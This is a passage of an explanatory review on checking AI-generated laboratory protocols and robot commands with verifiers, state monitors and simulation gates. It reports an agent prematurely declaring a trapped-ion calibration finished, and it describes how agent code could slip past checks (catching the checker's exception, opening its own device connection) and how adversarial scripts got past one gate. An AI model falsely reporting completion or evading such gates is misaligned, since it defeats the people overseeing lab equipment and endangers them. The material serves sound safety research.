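CLAIRify's main results are dated because it used a version of GPT-3. It produced valid plans for 105 of 108 published procedures, compared with 92 for an older rule-based translator. Chemists preferred CLAIRify's plan 75 times and the older system's 13 times.

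Without an inventory of what the robot has, a verifier mostly checks whether a plan is well formed. Of the 642 errors the verifier caught in the published procedures, 627 concerned the form of the file, such as a missing property or a misused tag, and only 15 concerned an undeclared piece of hardware or reagent. In a second set of 40 household experiments, the team also gave the verifier an inventory, and undeclared items made up 47 of 116 errors.

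The verifier missed several faults. Plans reused a vessel without washing it, left out units, or specified heating with `temp="boiling point"` and `time="until it becomes white"`. The verifier checked that a temperature was present but not that it was a number, so a simple type check would have caught both of the quoted values.

A more serious fault appears in a plan that Skreta and colleagues present as a success. The original procedure cools a solution of an oxidising agent to 0 °C and adds a second solution drop by drop. CLAIRify's plan cools the second flask while it is still empty, then fills it and transfers the contents to the first flask, which was never cooled. This matters because cooling and slow addition are common ways to keep a reaction from overheating. Every line of the plan is valid XDL, so passing a check on form should not give anyone confidence that a plan is free of such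 mistakes.

The team ran a few plans on a real robot arm, with harmless materials. The robot used vinegar to change the colour of red cabbage juice, and it made lemonade.

By 2026, language models were translating real syntheses for robots. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin in which an agent extracts procedures from the chemical literature and translates them into XDL. Software simulates each procedure for the specific hardware, and a robot then carries it out. The team ran six syntheses from the literature on two robotic platforms. These runs are much better evidence than a valid file that translated protocols are executable, but six selected syntheses do not show how often the translation goes wrong.

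Better models also make fewer mistakes to begin with. Kumar and colleagues report that in AutoLabs, which translates instructions into files for liquid-handling robots, stronger reasoning models cut errors in quantities by more than 85%. This probably changes what a verifier is useful for, because current models rarely omit a required property and their remaining errors are more likely to be ones like choosing the wrong flask.

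### When a model has the last word

A second model can look for such errors by comparing the translation with the original. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to ELISAs, tests that measure a protein with antibodies in a plate of small wells. A first model turns the written protocol into a structured list of steps. A rule engine turns the list into machine commands, so that "wash four times" becomes 34 commands with the right pipette tips and coordinates. The second model then looks for missing steps, wrong values and steps in the wrong order, and sends back any problems it finds. The system allows three attempts.

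The rule engine is deterministic, so the same list always produces the same commands. It was also faster and more accurate than GPT-5 writing the commands directly. But a model decides whether the result may run, and how well it did so depended heavily on the model. On 30 protocols, feedback from Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the accuracy of some smaller translators from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8. Feedback from GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick had little effect, which Choi and colleagues attribute to those models approving work too readily.

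Claude, the best judge, still approved poor work. It passed about 40% of the protocols from the weakest translator, GPT-4.1-nano, whose final average accuracy was about 0.13. Even if every rejected protocol scored zero, the approved ones would average only about 0.13 / 0.4 ≈ 0.33. "Cross-model verified" therefore does not guarantee even that the commands match the protocol. The problem is much smaller with a strong translator such as GPT-5, which scored 0.998 before any feedback.

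Choi and colleagues also ran two protocols on real equipment, one of which measured the protein in five serum samples. The robot carried it out as written, but the samples came out at 2.2 to 4.5 micrograms per millilitre, below the range of the calibration standards, which started at 5. A later section covers the rules about the assay itself that are needed to catch this problem.

### LabCompiler's five stages

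*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) presents a more elaborate system. It repairs the written protocol before translating it, because a faithful translation would reproduce any mistakes in the protocol.

| Stage | What happens | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The system looks for defects and corrects them, in at most 12 rounds | A language model, plus some fixed checks |
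| Semantic graph | Each operation becomes a node with its materials and values, linked to the operations it depends on | A language model |
| Action graph | The operations become standard actions, of which there are 26 types | Fixed rules |
| Matching | Groups of actions go to one of 45 devices, or to a person | Rules and a table of what each device can do |
| Device check | The system tests the code for each device against its limits, and in a simulator if there is one | Fixed limits and the simulator |

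If a defect remains after 12 rounds of repair, the protocol does not go on to automated execution. The model cannot override the fixed checks by reporting no problems, but it does judge the science, including whether the context justifies filling in a missing value. LabCompiler labels a protocol that passes this stage "verified", but Li and colleagues state that this is an internal status and not a formal proof of scientific correctness.

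Rules turn the first graph into the second without interpretation. They convert "200 ul" to a number with a standard unit, and they expand "add 100 µL of blue dye to every occupied well" into 17 transfers if there are 17 such wells. They leave missing values empty instead of inserting defaults. They also preserve any mistake in the first graph. If the model has written 37 °C where the protocol says 4 °C, the second graph will contain 37 °C, correctly formatted.

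That first graph is usually accurate. On 50 protocols, two language models scored the final graphs 94.6 to 96.4 out of 100 for preserving the operations, details and relations in the text. Rewording the protocols made little difference.

Matching and device checks are evidence that a protocol can run on this equipment. For example, one plate washer accepts 50 to 3,000 microlitres in steps of 50, so a request for 120 microlitres would fail. Eight of the 45 devices, including both centrifuges, have no simulator, and for these LabCompiler only compares each command with the device's permitted settings. Its limits for the centrifuges cover speed, duration and acceleration, but not whether the tubes are balanced, and an unbalanced rotor can wreck a centrifuge even at a permitted speed.

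### How much LabCompiler repairs

To test the repair stage, the team introduced one error into each of 2,000 sound biological protocols, 500 for each of four kinds of error. Each system had to name the kind of error and correct the protocol. Two language models scored the corrections. Experts also scored a sample, and their averages differed from the models' by less than two points. The table compares LabCompiler with Claude Opus 5, the best single model at naming errors.

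| Error introduced | LabCompiler: kind named correctly (%) | LabCompiler: repair score (of 100) | Claude Opus 5: kind named correctly (%) | Claude Opus 5: repair score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical step deleted | 93.8 | 44.4 | 78.4 | 38.9 |
| Vague wording in place of a value or operation | 64.2 | 35.3 | 47.4 | 25.3 |
| Wrong value or reagent | 85.6 | 63.9 | 79.4 | 61.2 |
| Contradiction between steps | 66.8 | 72.4 | 54.4 | 56.2 |

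LabCompiler nearly always detected that a step was missing but often failed to restore it correctly. That would be acceptable if it then stopped and asked someone. Its low repair score for vague wording may understate its usefulness. If the altered protocol replaces "500 microlitres" with "an appropriate amount", the right response is often to ask, but the score measures whether LabCompiler recovers the original instruction.

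LabCompiler got these scores using a memory of lessons from 400 other altered protocols with the same four kinds of error. Without the memory, its average repair score fell from 54.0 to 46.9, about the same as the coding agent Codex scored with GPT-5.6 Sol. But LabCompiler runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 35.9 by itself, so the structure around the model helps a good deal. In a separate test without the memory, LabCompiler scored 47.0 with repeated rounds of repair and 40.9 with a single round.

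The team also collected 259 protocols with real errors from iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology. With its memory, LabCompiler correctly identified the kind of error in 76.8% of them and scored 55.5 for repairs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone scored 43.6% and 39.5. The memory contained no iGEM protocols, so its lessons carried over to real mistakes. However, every protocol in both sets contains an error, so the results do not show how often LabCompiler would wrongly change a sound one.

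The later stages did not do much better. For 100 protocols, experts divided the work into 643 units and decided which a machine could do. LabCompiler assigned 74.7% of the units correctly, and 63.3% of the automated units ended with code that passed the device checks. Most of the remaining failures waste time but are not dangerous, because rejected code does not run. Code that passes may still not carry out the intended experiment faithfully. Two language models scored all the automated units on this, and the average was 53.8 out of 100, counting units without working code as zero, or roughly 85 for the units that passed. None of these tests involved a real experiment.

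LabCompiler's device checks also don't test whether two substances react. Adding a check like BioScript's to the action graph would be fairly natural, since each transfer there names its source and destination. A laboratory could then have fixed rules for all three claims. But a compiler can check only the contents that the protocol declares. If yesterday's run left acid in a flask that today's protocol lists as empty, the check will approve adding bleach to it. Preventing that requires a record of what is on the bench, which systems such as BioProAgent try to keep.

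## Rules about the state of the laboratory

A checker must keep a record of the bench from one protocol to the next to catch hazards such as acid left over from yesterday. The record consists of state variables, which store the current values of facts such as whether a door is open, what a flask contains or whether a robot arm is holding something. Most commands change some of these values. The checker reads the current values before it allows a command, so it may block a command in the afternoon that it allowed in the morning.

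### One rule in three forms

In one example, a device weighs powder into vials behind a glass door, and a robot arm brings and fetches the vials. The rule is that the arm may enter the device only if the door is open.

The simplest way to write this rule is as a precondition. Each action also has a postcondition, which is what should be true afterwards.

| Action | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
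| Open the door | None | The door is open |
| Close the door | None | The door is closed |
| Move the arm into the device | The door is open | The arm is inside |

In temporal logic, the rule becomes

always (if the arm enters, then the door is open),

or G(*enter* → *open*) in symbols. *Enter* and *open* are simple statements that are true or false at each moment. A review of these methods for robots, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), explains that a labelling function marks each state of the robot with the statements that hold in it, such as "The robot is in the lab". The formula then applies to the sequence of labels.

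A monitor can test the formula during a run with an automaton, which has a few states and moves between them as commands arrive. The monitor doesn't have to store the history of the run, because the automaton's current state contains everything about the past that matters to the rule.

| Current state | Next state after "open door" | After "close door" | After "enter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open | Closed | Violation |
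| Open | Open | Closed | Open |

Other commands leave the state unchanged, and nothing leads out of "Violation".

Systopia's *Robotic Arm Testbed*, a web page from a research group at the University of British Columbia, lists the steps of a real workflow for dosing a vial and moving it to a shaker. To test the rules, the unsafe version below leaves out one step.

| Command | State in the safe sequence | State in the unsafe sequence |
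|---|---|---|
| (start) | Closed | Closed |
| Open the door | Open | Open |
| Enter to deliver the vial | Open | Open |
| Close the door | Closed | Closed |
| Dose the powder | Closed | Closed |
| Open the door | Open | (command missing) |
| Enter to fetch the vial | Open | Violation |

The monitor computes the next state before it passes a command on, so in the unsafe sequence it blocks the command before the arm moves towards the glass. The same command also appears in the safe sequence, where it does no harm.

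This automaton would let the door close on an arm that is still inside. Preventing that requires a second rule and a second variable for the arm's position.

For a fixed script, a static check could follow the same automaton through the commands in advance and find the missing step. Checking during the run helps when the actual state of the bench differs from the recorded state, but the checker has to query the device to confirm that the door opened. Otherwise, if the door jams, the command "open door" still moves the automaton to "Open", and the monitor lets the arm hit the glass.

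### RABIT

*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker whose rules cover the state of the laboratory. The researchers built it with the Hein Lab, which combines robotics with synthetic organic chemistry at the University of British Columbia. Its equipment includes a robot arm, a dosing device, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a shaker and a hotplate. Programmers there have broken the dosing device's glass door by forgetting to include the command that opens it.

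The team took RABIT's rules from three months of recorded commands, checks already in the laboratory's scripts, and the laboratory's researchers, who settled conflicts between the sources. RABIT sorts equipment into four types: containers, robot arms, dosing systems, and devices that perform an action such as heating or shaking. Each type has its own state variables, preconditions and postconditions.

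Eleven general rules should apply in most laboratories. For example, an arm already holding an object cannot pick up another, and a heater cannot exceed its temperature limit. Four more rules are specific to the Hein Lab. One allows liquid into a container only if the container already holds solid. Another requires the red dot on the centrifuge to face north before the arm loads a vial.

RABIT handles each command as follows:

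1. At the start of the run, it asks every device for its status and fills in the state variables.
2. When the script sends a command, RABIT tests the preconditions. If one fails, it stops the experiment and alerts the user.
3. If the command moves an arm, RABIT also checks that no object occupies the target location. With a simulator attached, it checks the whole path.
4. It uses the postconditions to work out the state it expects after the command.
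5. The device carries out the command, and RABIT asks for the status of all devices again.
6. If the actual state differs from the expected one, RABIT reports a malfunction and stops. Otherwise, it goes on to the next command.

The last step deals with the jammed door if the device can sense its door's position. RABIT is a symbolic check that applies fixed rules to real equipment.

It stops the experiment because the Hein Lab asked for that, but Wattoo and colleagues warn that stopping can itself be dangerous. For example, a person could bump into a robot arm that has halted while holding a volatile substance. In such cases, a laboratory may need a planned way to reach a safe position instead of stopping immediately.

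### Sixteen bugs

The team first deliberately broke every rule, using a simulator and a testbed with inexpensive arms and mock devices made of cardboard or toys. RABIT caught every violation, so the software at least enforces its rules as written.

A harder test used mistakes that the rules might not cover. A collaborator played an inexperienced programmer and made 16 potentially unsafe changes to working scripts, such as deleting a command or entering the wrong coordinates. RABIT caught 8 of them at first, 12 after the team modified it, and 13 with the simulator. It raised no false alarms.

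The first figure is the best guide to how RABIT would handle new mistakes, because the team made its changes after seeing the bugs. But one person wrote all 16 bugs, and Wattoo and colleagues say that readers should not expect the same detection rate in practice. The modified version did best on the bugs that would cause the most expensive damage.

| Possible damage | Bugs | Caught after the changes, without the simulator |
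|---|---|---|
| Broken expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |
| Damage to walls, the platform or inexpensive objects | 6 | 4 |
| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |

Several of RABIT's initial misses involved information it lacked. In one, a script sent one arm to a spot next to another arm, and the two collided. The arms came from different manufacturers and used separate coordinate systems. The team tried converting both to a shared system, but the positions were off by 3 centimetres on average, so it instead let only one arm move at a time, with the other parked, or put a virtual wall between them.

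In another case, the script left out the command to pick up a vial, and the experiment continued without one. RABIT's rules allow an arm to place an object only if it is holding one. But the gripper had no pressure sensor and there were no cameras, so RABIT could not detect whether the arm held anything, and better rules would not have helped.

RABIT also treated an arm as the same size whether or not it was holding a vial, so when the arm went too low, the vial hit the platform before RABIT raised an alarm. The flaw was easy to fix.

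RABIT also missed a case in which one of the two arms was sent to a position it could not reach. The arm skipped the move without reporting an error, and RABIT did not raise an alarm. Skipping a move can be dangerous if it was meant to steer the arm around an obstacle, because the arm then takes a direct path to the next position. When the team replayed such a case in the simulator, RABIT detected the collision.

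### The cost of using RABIT

RABIT adds about 0.03 seconds (1.5%) to each command without the simulator, which is too little to notice. Using the simulator raises the delay to about 2 seconds, more than doubling the time per command. Most of this delay comes from the simulator's graphical display, which the team planned to bypass.

Setting up RABIT takes more effort. After half an hour of training, one Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment in configuration files, which the RABIT team then took about four hours to correct. The researcher had typed a minus sign instead of a plus in one coordinate, which would have put an object in the wrong place and made the checks on it useless. The researcher said they could not have set it up without help, but expected maintenance to be fairly simple. They would recommend RABIT mainly for training newcomers and for setting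 up or changing workflows.

Seven hours is not much for equipment that stays in place for years, but the descriptions could easily become outdated in a laboratory that rearranges its bench every week. RABIT also models every device as a box, which matches the shape of a hotplate better than that of a round centrifuge.

The team visited a second laboratory at the university, the Berlinguette Lab, and judged that most of its devices would fit the four types, but did not install RABIT there. That laboratory had stopped using safety sensors because of possible malfunctions and frequent false alarms. RABIT's lack of false alarms is therefore encouraging, but adding sensors to detect what it misses could introduce them.

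### When an agent writes the script

The team built RABIT to catch mistakes in human-written scripts and tested it on the kinds of mistakes that students make. A year later, *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs* (2025) discussed language models as programmers for self-driving laboratories. If a model can only call ready-made tools, people can inspect the tools' code beforehand. A model that writes new code is more flexible, but running that code without inspection can be a substantial security risk. Models also generate plausible but nonexistent functions for unfamiliar software.

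RABIT's rules apply equally well to an agent's commands, and a call to a made-up function would usually fail. A greater concern is that RABIT stops a script by raising an exception, Python's signal for an error, and a Python program can catch an exception and carry on. An agent that routinely adds error handling might catch the exception without intending to evade the check. RABIT would still have blocked the unsafe command, but the rest of the script could continue from a state that its author had not expected. Agent-written code could also open its own connection to a device and avoid the check entirely. A laboratory that uses agents should therefore put the check in a separate program that controls the only connection to the equipment.

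*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a robot laboratory that agents operate through such an intermediate program, called a bridge. The bridge refuses to start a series of experiments if another is running, if a technician has not completed the setup, or if the robot has no vials. It can check all these preconditions on the state of the laboratory without a language model.

The bridge also keeps important parts of its record on disk, so that restarting the server does not erase them. If the program controlling an experiment dies, the bridge puts the robot in an error state when the bridge restarts, because the experiment may no longer match the record. A checker that reset its record to "door closed, arm empty" could be wrong about both. An automated test suite covers a simulated platform and a full dry run of the experiment software. These tests are a good way to find faults in the bridge,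 but they do not measure how many unsafe commands it would miss.

### BioProAgent's state machine

*BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns a request for a biology experiment into code for laboratory instruments. The agent's state machine mainly tracks the work's progress, such as whether there is a draft and whether it has passed its check. After every step, the first rule that applies in a fixed list determines what the agent must do next.

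| Priority | Condition | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code failed the physical check | Correct the code |
| 2 | The draft failed the scientific check | Correct the draft |
| 3 | The agent has background knowledge but no draft | Write a draft |
| 4 | The draft passed the scientific check | Write the code |
| 5 | The draft has not been through the scientific check | Check the draft |
| 6 | The code passed the physical check | Finish |

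The language model writes and corrects the code, but it cannot skip a stage, so code that fails the physical check does not run.

If the table is read literally, a normal job never finishes. When the code passes, the approved draft still exists, so rule 4 applies before rule 6 and the agent writes the code again. BioProAgent did finish its test tasks, so the software must do something that the table omits. This error is a safe one, but it shows that a fixed rule can be wrong even when it looks reasonable. A model checker would find it at once, because the five signals that drive the machine have only 2³ × 3² = 72 combinations.

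The two checks are very different. For the scientific check, a language model reads the draft and decides whether it passes, looking at matters such as missing controls and biosafety. It is a useful review but not a hard boundary. The physical check uses a fixed rule engine and a registry of limits for 22 instruments. For a program *P*, the result is

*K*(*P*) = product of Check(*o*, *c*) over every operation *o* in *P* and every limit *c* of the instrument it uses.

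Each Check is 1 if the operation respects the limit and 0 if it does not, so a single violation makes the product 0 and the program fails. Suppose a program heats a plate within its limits and then spins a sample at 25,000 times gravity in a rotor limited to 15,000. The product is 1 × 0 = 0, and the program fails.

Some rules depend on earlier steps. For example, the engine rejects a program that seals a plate and then adds a reagent to it, and the agent has to put the steps in the right order. But the engine reads only the code and the registry and has no sensor on the bench, so this check would also miss acid left in a supposedly empty flask.

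A correction can also satisfy the rule but change the experiment. In the centrifuge example from Liu and colleagues, the agent lowered the speed to 15,000 and left the time at 15 minutes. The rotor is safe, but the sample may not separate properly. In another example, the code referred to a plate that did not exist, and the agent replaced it with `plate_1`. The name is valid, but the check can't verify that it is the plate the scientist meant.

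### What 95.6% compliance means

Liu and colleagues tested code generation on 41 short synthetic-biology experiments, all in simulation. They compared BioProAgent with other agents and with models that wrote the code directly from a prompt. One of the agents used ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. All four agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

| System | Physical compliance (%) | Parameter accuracy (%) |
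|---|---|---|
| BioProAgent | 95.6 | 61.0 |
| AutoGPT agent | 91.1 | 46.8 |
| Reflexion agent | 53.4 | 40.3 |
| ReAct agent | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted directly | 99.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 99.5 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted directly | 99.5 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, prompted directly | 98.8 | 22.2 |
| Kimi K2, prompted directly | 97.1 | 21.5 |

The paper's headline comparison is 95.6% against 21.0%, but every directly prompted model had a higher compliance score than BioProAgent. Liu and colleagues explain that these models wrote simple, cautious code. Such code has fewer places where it could break a limit, but its low parameter accuracy, as graded by a language model, shows that it also leaves out much of the experiment. BioProAgent's main advantage over these models is that it writes much more accurate code with only slightly lower compliance.

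The rule engine scores physical compliance by starting each program at 100% and subtracting 20 points for every serious violation and 5 for every warning. The average score is therefore not the percentage of safe programs, and an average of 95.6% could mean slightly less than one warning per program or a serious violation in about every fifth program. For a hard limit, it would be more useful to know how many programs with a serious violation the system approved.

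The ReAct agent could use the same rule engine but was not required to, and often did not. Its low score does not necessarily mean that it wrote dangerous code. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues put errors into 30 programs, which then had an average compliance of 78.2%. After ReAct tried to fix them, compliance fell to 0%. According to its logs, it often stopped without producing any code, so missing output probably explains much of the drop.

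BioProAgent fixed 27 of the 30 programs in that test, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode fixed 28 from a single prompt, without the state machine. A strong model can therefore correct errors about as well as the whole system, at least in a small test. The physical check is still worth keeping because it applies every time, including when the model misses an error.

Removing the checks from BioProAgent lowered its compliance on the 41 experiments from 95.6% to 90.2%. Removing the state machine lowered it to 4.9%, far below what the same model scored from a direct prompt. Most of the benefit in this comparison therefore came from preventing a complicated agent from failing.

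### A gate on a real robot

Some of the same researchers later applied a state-based check to a robot arm in *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), where agents prepared solutions with a target pH using an electronic balance and a water-quality meter. Before each action, a gate checks whether the command is well formed, fits the current stage of the procedure, and is physically feasible. For example, the arm cannot pick up the pH meter while holding a test tube. If a command fails any of these checks, the gate blocks it and returns the reason to the agent.

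The evaluation covered 12 runs, with three models and four ways of organising the agent. The gate blocked 27 actions, 15 of them in a single run with Qwen3.5. When agents received notes from earlier experiments, the average fell from 6 blocked actions per run to 0.67, evidently because they learned to propose fewer actions that the gate would block. The count does not show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, or whether any unsafe actions got through.

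People write the gate's rules, but some of the information the gate applies them to comes from a model. At the start of a run, a vision-language model identifies the objects in a camera image, and the system uses the result to build its record of the bench. Readings from the balance and the pH meter update the record later. If the model mistakes a full beaker for an empty one, the gate will apply the right rule to false information about the beaker. A hard boundary therefore needs trustworthy measurements as well as fixed rules, at least for the variables that matter most to safety.

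### AgentSpec

General-purpose systems enforce rules on agents of many kinds. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. The door rule would look roughly like this:

```
rule @closed_door
trigger enter_device
check !door_open
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent proposes to enter the device, AgentSpec evaluates the check and stops the agent if the door is not open. A programmer has to supply the function `door_open`, which might query a sensor. Instead of stopping the agent, AgentSpec can ask a person, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider, depending on the rule. A rule that has the model reconsider is not a hard boundary, because the model decides what happens next.

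Without AgentSpec, an agent in a simulated household carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With AgentSpec, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of these hazards, so the test shows that the rules work on known dangers but provides little evidence about new ones.

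AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule applies, so an action that no rule covers goes ahead. A laboratory could reverse this default with a rule that stops every action not on an approved list. Wang and colleagues use a similar list in one rule, which allows pouring only onto listed objects, such as houseplants.

### Deadlines and early warnings

Some rules require something to happen within a certain time. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that handles such rules with a countdown. One traffic rule gives a car 10 seconds to start moving once the light is green and the road is clear.

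The monitor from the first section, which cuts the heat if the water hasn't warmed after ten minutes, could work the same way. It would count down the minutes from ten when the heater turns on. The count would stop if the probe showed the water warming, and the monitor would enter "Violation" if the count reached zero first.

ProbGuard tries to warn earlier by learning what usually happens next. It describes each moment of past runs by a few yes-or-no facts, then counts how often one combination leads to another. Suppose an agent has been in the state "probe out, heater off" 50 times. It put the probe back next in 45 cases and turned on the heater in 5. If nothing else can go wrong, the estimated chance of staying safe is 45/50 = 90%. A monitor with a threshold of 95% would therefore intervene while the heater is still off. (The actual system also allows for transitions that are possible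 but have not occurred yet.)

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a fairly old model. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter.

| Response to a predicted danger | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6 | 59.4 |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2 | 49.0 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2 | 20.3 |
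| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.1 | 47.7 |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe outcomes but also blocked most of the work. Warning the model allowed much more of the work, but a warning is only input text that the model can ignore. In the driving tests, a threshold of 0.3 caused no false alarms on safe runs, while 0.7 caused them on every safe run.

ProbGuard's estimates also rest on little data, with 30 runs for each task. Each household task would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to give 95% confidence that the estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. The counts also describe only one agent's behavior, so a laboratory that switched to a new model would need to collect them again. ProbGuard is better suited to warning a person or slowing an experiment than to making the final decision, and a fixed rule can still block the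 dangerous command.

The published tests of AgentSpec cover software, household tasks and driving, and those of ProbGuard cover household tasks and driving. Neither set includes a laboratory task. LabGuard applies similar rules to simulated laboratory robots. Yang and colleagues cite AgentSpec as earlier work but did not compare it with LabGuard.

Deadlines may matter more in a laboratory than in a household because reactions can run unattended for hours. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes using *Safe-SDL* as a gate that checks each command before it runs and keeps monitoring timing rules, including during long waits. If a deadline passed or the measurements became unreliable, the gate would block further actions and start a predefined procedure to end the run safely. As of October 2026, the gate was still a design and had not been systematically tested on hardware.

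## Simulating each command before it reaches the equipment

RABIT takes about 0.03 seconds to check a command, which hardly matters for a robot arm. In experiments with trapped ions (charged atoms held in a vacuum by electric fields), a laser pulse can last 5 microseconds. Thousands of these pulses would fit into the time of one RABIT check, so a checker has to approve the whole script before the script starts.

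Reading the script may not be enough, because a script can calculate its values as it runs. Here is one for the hotplate:

```
for i in range(5):
    set_temperature(20 + 15 * i)
```

Suppose the limit for this experiment is 75 °C. No number in the script is above 75, but the loop sets the hotplate to 20, 35, 50, 65 and finally 80 °C. The simplest way to discover this is to run the script without the hotplate. A simulation gate does so in four steps:

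1. It runs the agent's code with simulated devices in place of the real ones.
2. It records every operation the code would have performed. This record is called a trace.
3. It compares each operation in the trace with preset limits.
4. It releases the script if every operation is within its limits, and blocks it otherwise.

The comparison is an ordinary rule check. The simulation's job is to produce the actual values for the rules to test.

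### The trapped-ion gate

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of this kind from Duke University and the University of Maryland. ARTIQ is an open-source system that controls lasers and other equipment with nanosecond precision. The agent writes ARTIQ scripts in Python instead of choosing from ready-made routines. It can send them only to a separate program, the safety filter, which controls what reaches the equipment.

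The filter first screens the script's syntax for forbidden calls and imports, such as those that would let the script run other programs on the laboratory's computer. This screen recognises only the patterns it has rules for, so the team does not treat it as a guarantee.

Next, the filter runs the script in a simulator on a separate computer. The resulting trace lists the frequency, strength and phase of the signals that control the lasers, along with voltages and on-off pulses. The filter compares these values with limits that the laboratory's operators set for each device. Two devices of the same model can have different limits if one feeds something more delicate.

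The filter blocks a script if any value exceeds its limit. It also blocks a script that uses a device or function with no configured limits, and refers it to a person, who can add the missing limits or approve that one call. It does the same if the simulation can't produce a pass or fail result, for example because its computer is down. How much the filter protects depends on how completely the operators have described their equipment, which Wang and colleagues regard as the operators' responsibility.

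If the script passes, the filter issues an authorisation token. The token is valid only for that exact script, and the filter cancels it after one call, so an agent can't get approval for a harmless script and use it to run another. If the agent submits the same script again, the filter issues a new token without repeating the simulation. This saves time, but an operator who tightens a limit must also clear the old approvals by hand.

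Some actions need a person's approval even if the agent's script is fine, mainly those that could cause irreversible damage. The team restricted two devices more strictly. The filter rejects any script that operates the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms.

No language model takes part in the automatic decision.

### What the simulator represents

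The simulator is older than the gate, and its makers built it to test software. In *Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software*, Riesebos and Brown (2022) explain that it replaces each device's driver with a simplified model. For example, it models a signal generator as little more than a frequency and a phase, and a digital output as either on or off.

In tests based on 14 common experiments, the simulator ran 6.9 times as fast as the real hardware on average, largely because it doesn't wait during pauses. With suitable settings, its estimate of how long an experiment would take was off by 2.1% on average. The simulator can't reliably predict one kind of timing failure, in which a program schedules an operation for a time that has already passed. By default, it also accepts some code that the real system's compiler would reject.

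None of this models the ions or their response to light, so an approved script keeps the equipment within its limits but may still set the laser to the wrong frequency and measure nothing. Wang and colleagues deliberately limited what the gate checks so that people can verify its guarantees. They expect the agent to notice a useless experiment from its results.

### What the agent did with real ions

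At Duke, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, controlled a trap that held one calcium ion and one charged molecule. The team asked it to build the calibrations that physicists need before they can use such a trap. For each one, they gave it a short prompt and, where necessary, facts about the apparatus.

| Task | Result on the real apparatus | Advice from people |
|---|---|---|
| Cool the ions with a laser | Good enough for the later tasks | None |
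| Find the right laser frequency | Found | None |
| Cool the ions almost to their lowest energy of motion | 0.20 and 0.45 energy steps above the lowest level, on average, for two kinds of motion | Measure more carefully; make the procedure faster |
| Switch the calcium ion between two states | A pulse of 4.97 microseconds switches it | None |
| Measure how long the ion keeps a quantum superposition | 904 microseconds | None |
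| Cancel magnetic noise from the power line | Signal that had collapsed after about 180 microseconds lasted about 1,500 | Repeated advice on method |

When asked for a faster procedure, the agent switched to a different cooling method, which cut the time from about 80 milliseconds to 19.

The last task was much harder. Mains electricity produces a magnetic field that oscillates 60 times a second and disturbs the ion. The agent measured the disturbance and used a waveform generator to create an opposing field. As a check, the team measured at a fixed point in the mains cycle, when the field is always the same. The result was also about 1,500 microseconds, which is good evidence that the agent's field was cancelling the noise.

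People had to redirect the agent several times. It kept adjusting the strength and delay of the whole waveform after this had stopped helping, and it repeatedly declared the job finished too early. An operator had to point out that each frequency in the noise needed its own correction. When the team later asked the same model such questions in a fresh conversation, it answered correctly. Wang and colleagues think the long task history kept the agent on its original approach, though they note that this explanation comes from a single campaign.

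This advice was about getting good measurements, and the filter could not have supplied it. The simulation also did not cover the waveform generator. A person authorised the agent's calls to it, and one such authorisation can cover repeated use. The most impressive result therefore relied partly on human approval as well as on the simulation gate.

### Testing the gate

The team tested the filter itself at Maryland, on a separate ARTIQ system. This test used the real control electronics without measurements from trapped ions, although QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the Maryland laboratory, describes both sites as live trapped-ion experiments. The test shows that the software works with a second set of equipment, but it does not show that the agent can calibrate a second trap.

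The filter approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts in the test. If these are typical of what a laboratory runs, the true rate of false rejections is very likely below about 0.5%. The filter also blocked every command that would have taken a device beyond a configured limit, including commands whose values built up over a loop, like the 80 °C in the hotplate script.

A gate enforces only the limits that someone has configured. Two heaters might each stay within their own limits but together overload a fuse, and the gate can prevent this only if it also has a limit on their combined load.

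The team also tested the filter with scripts designed to get past it, and the filter approved some of them, so it protects much better against an agent's mistakes than against deliberate evasion. The team does not yet know how often risky code turns up in normal work and plans a long unattended deployment to find out.

### One simulated run and all possible runs

Whenever a script takes a measurement, the simulator has to generate an artificial result. In the trapped-ion gate, the simulated light detector always counts zero photons, as if the ion were dark. The trace therefore shows only what the script does when the ion is dark, not when it glows.

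The same problem can occur with a hotplate:

```
if read_probe() < 60:
    set_power(100)
```

Suppose the heater's power must stay at or below 80%, and the simulated probe always reads 60 °C. In the simulation, the condition is false, so the second line never runs and the trace contains no heating. On the bench, the water is at 22 °C, so the condition is true and the second line sets the heater to 100%, which breaks the limit.

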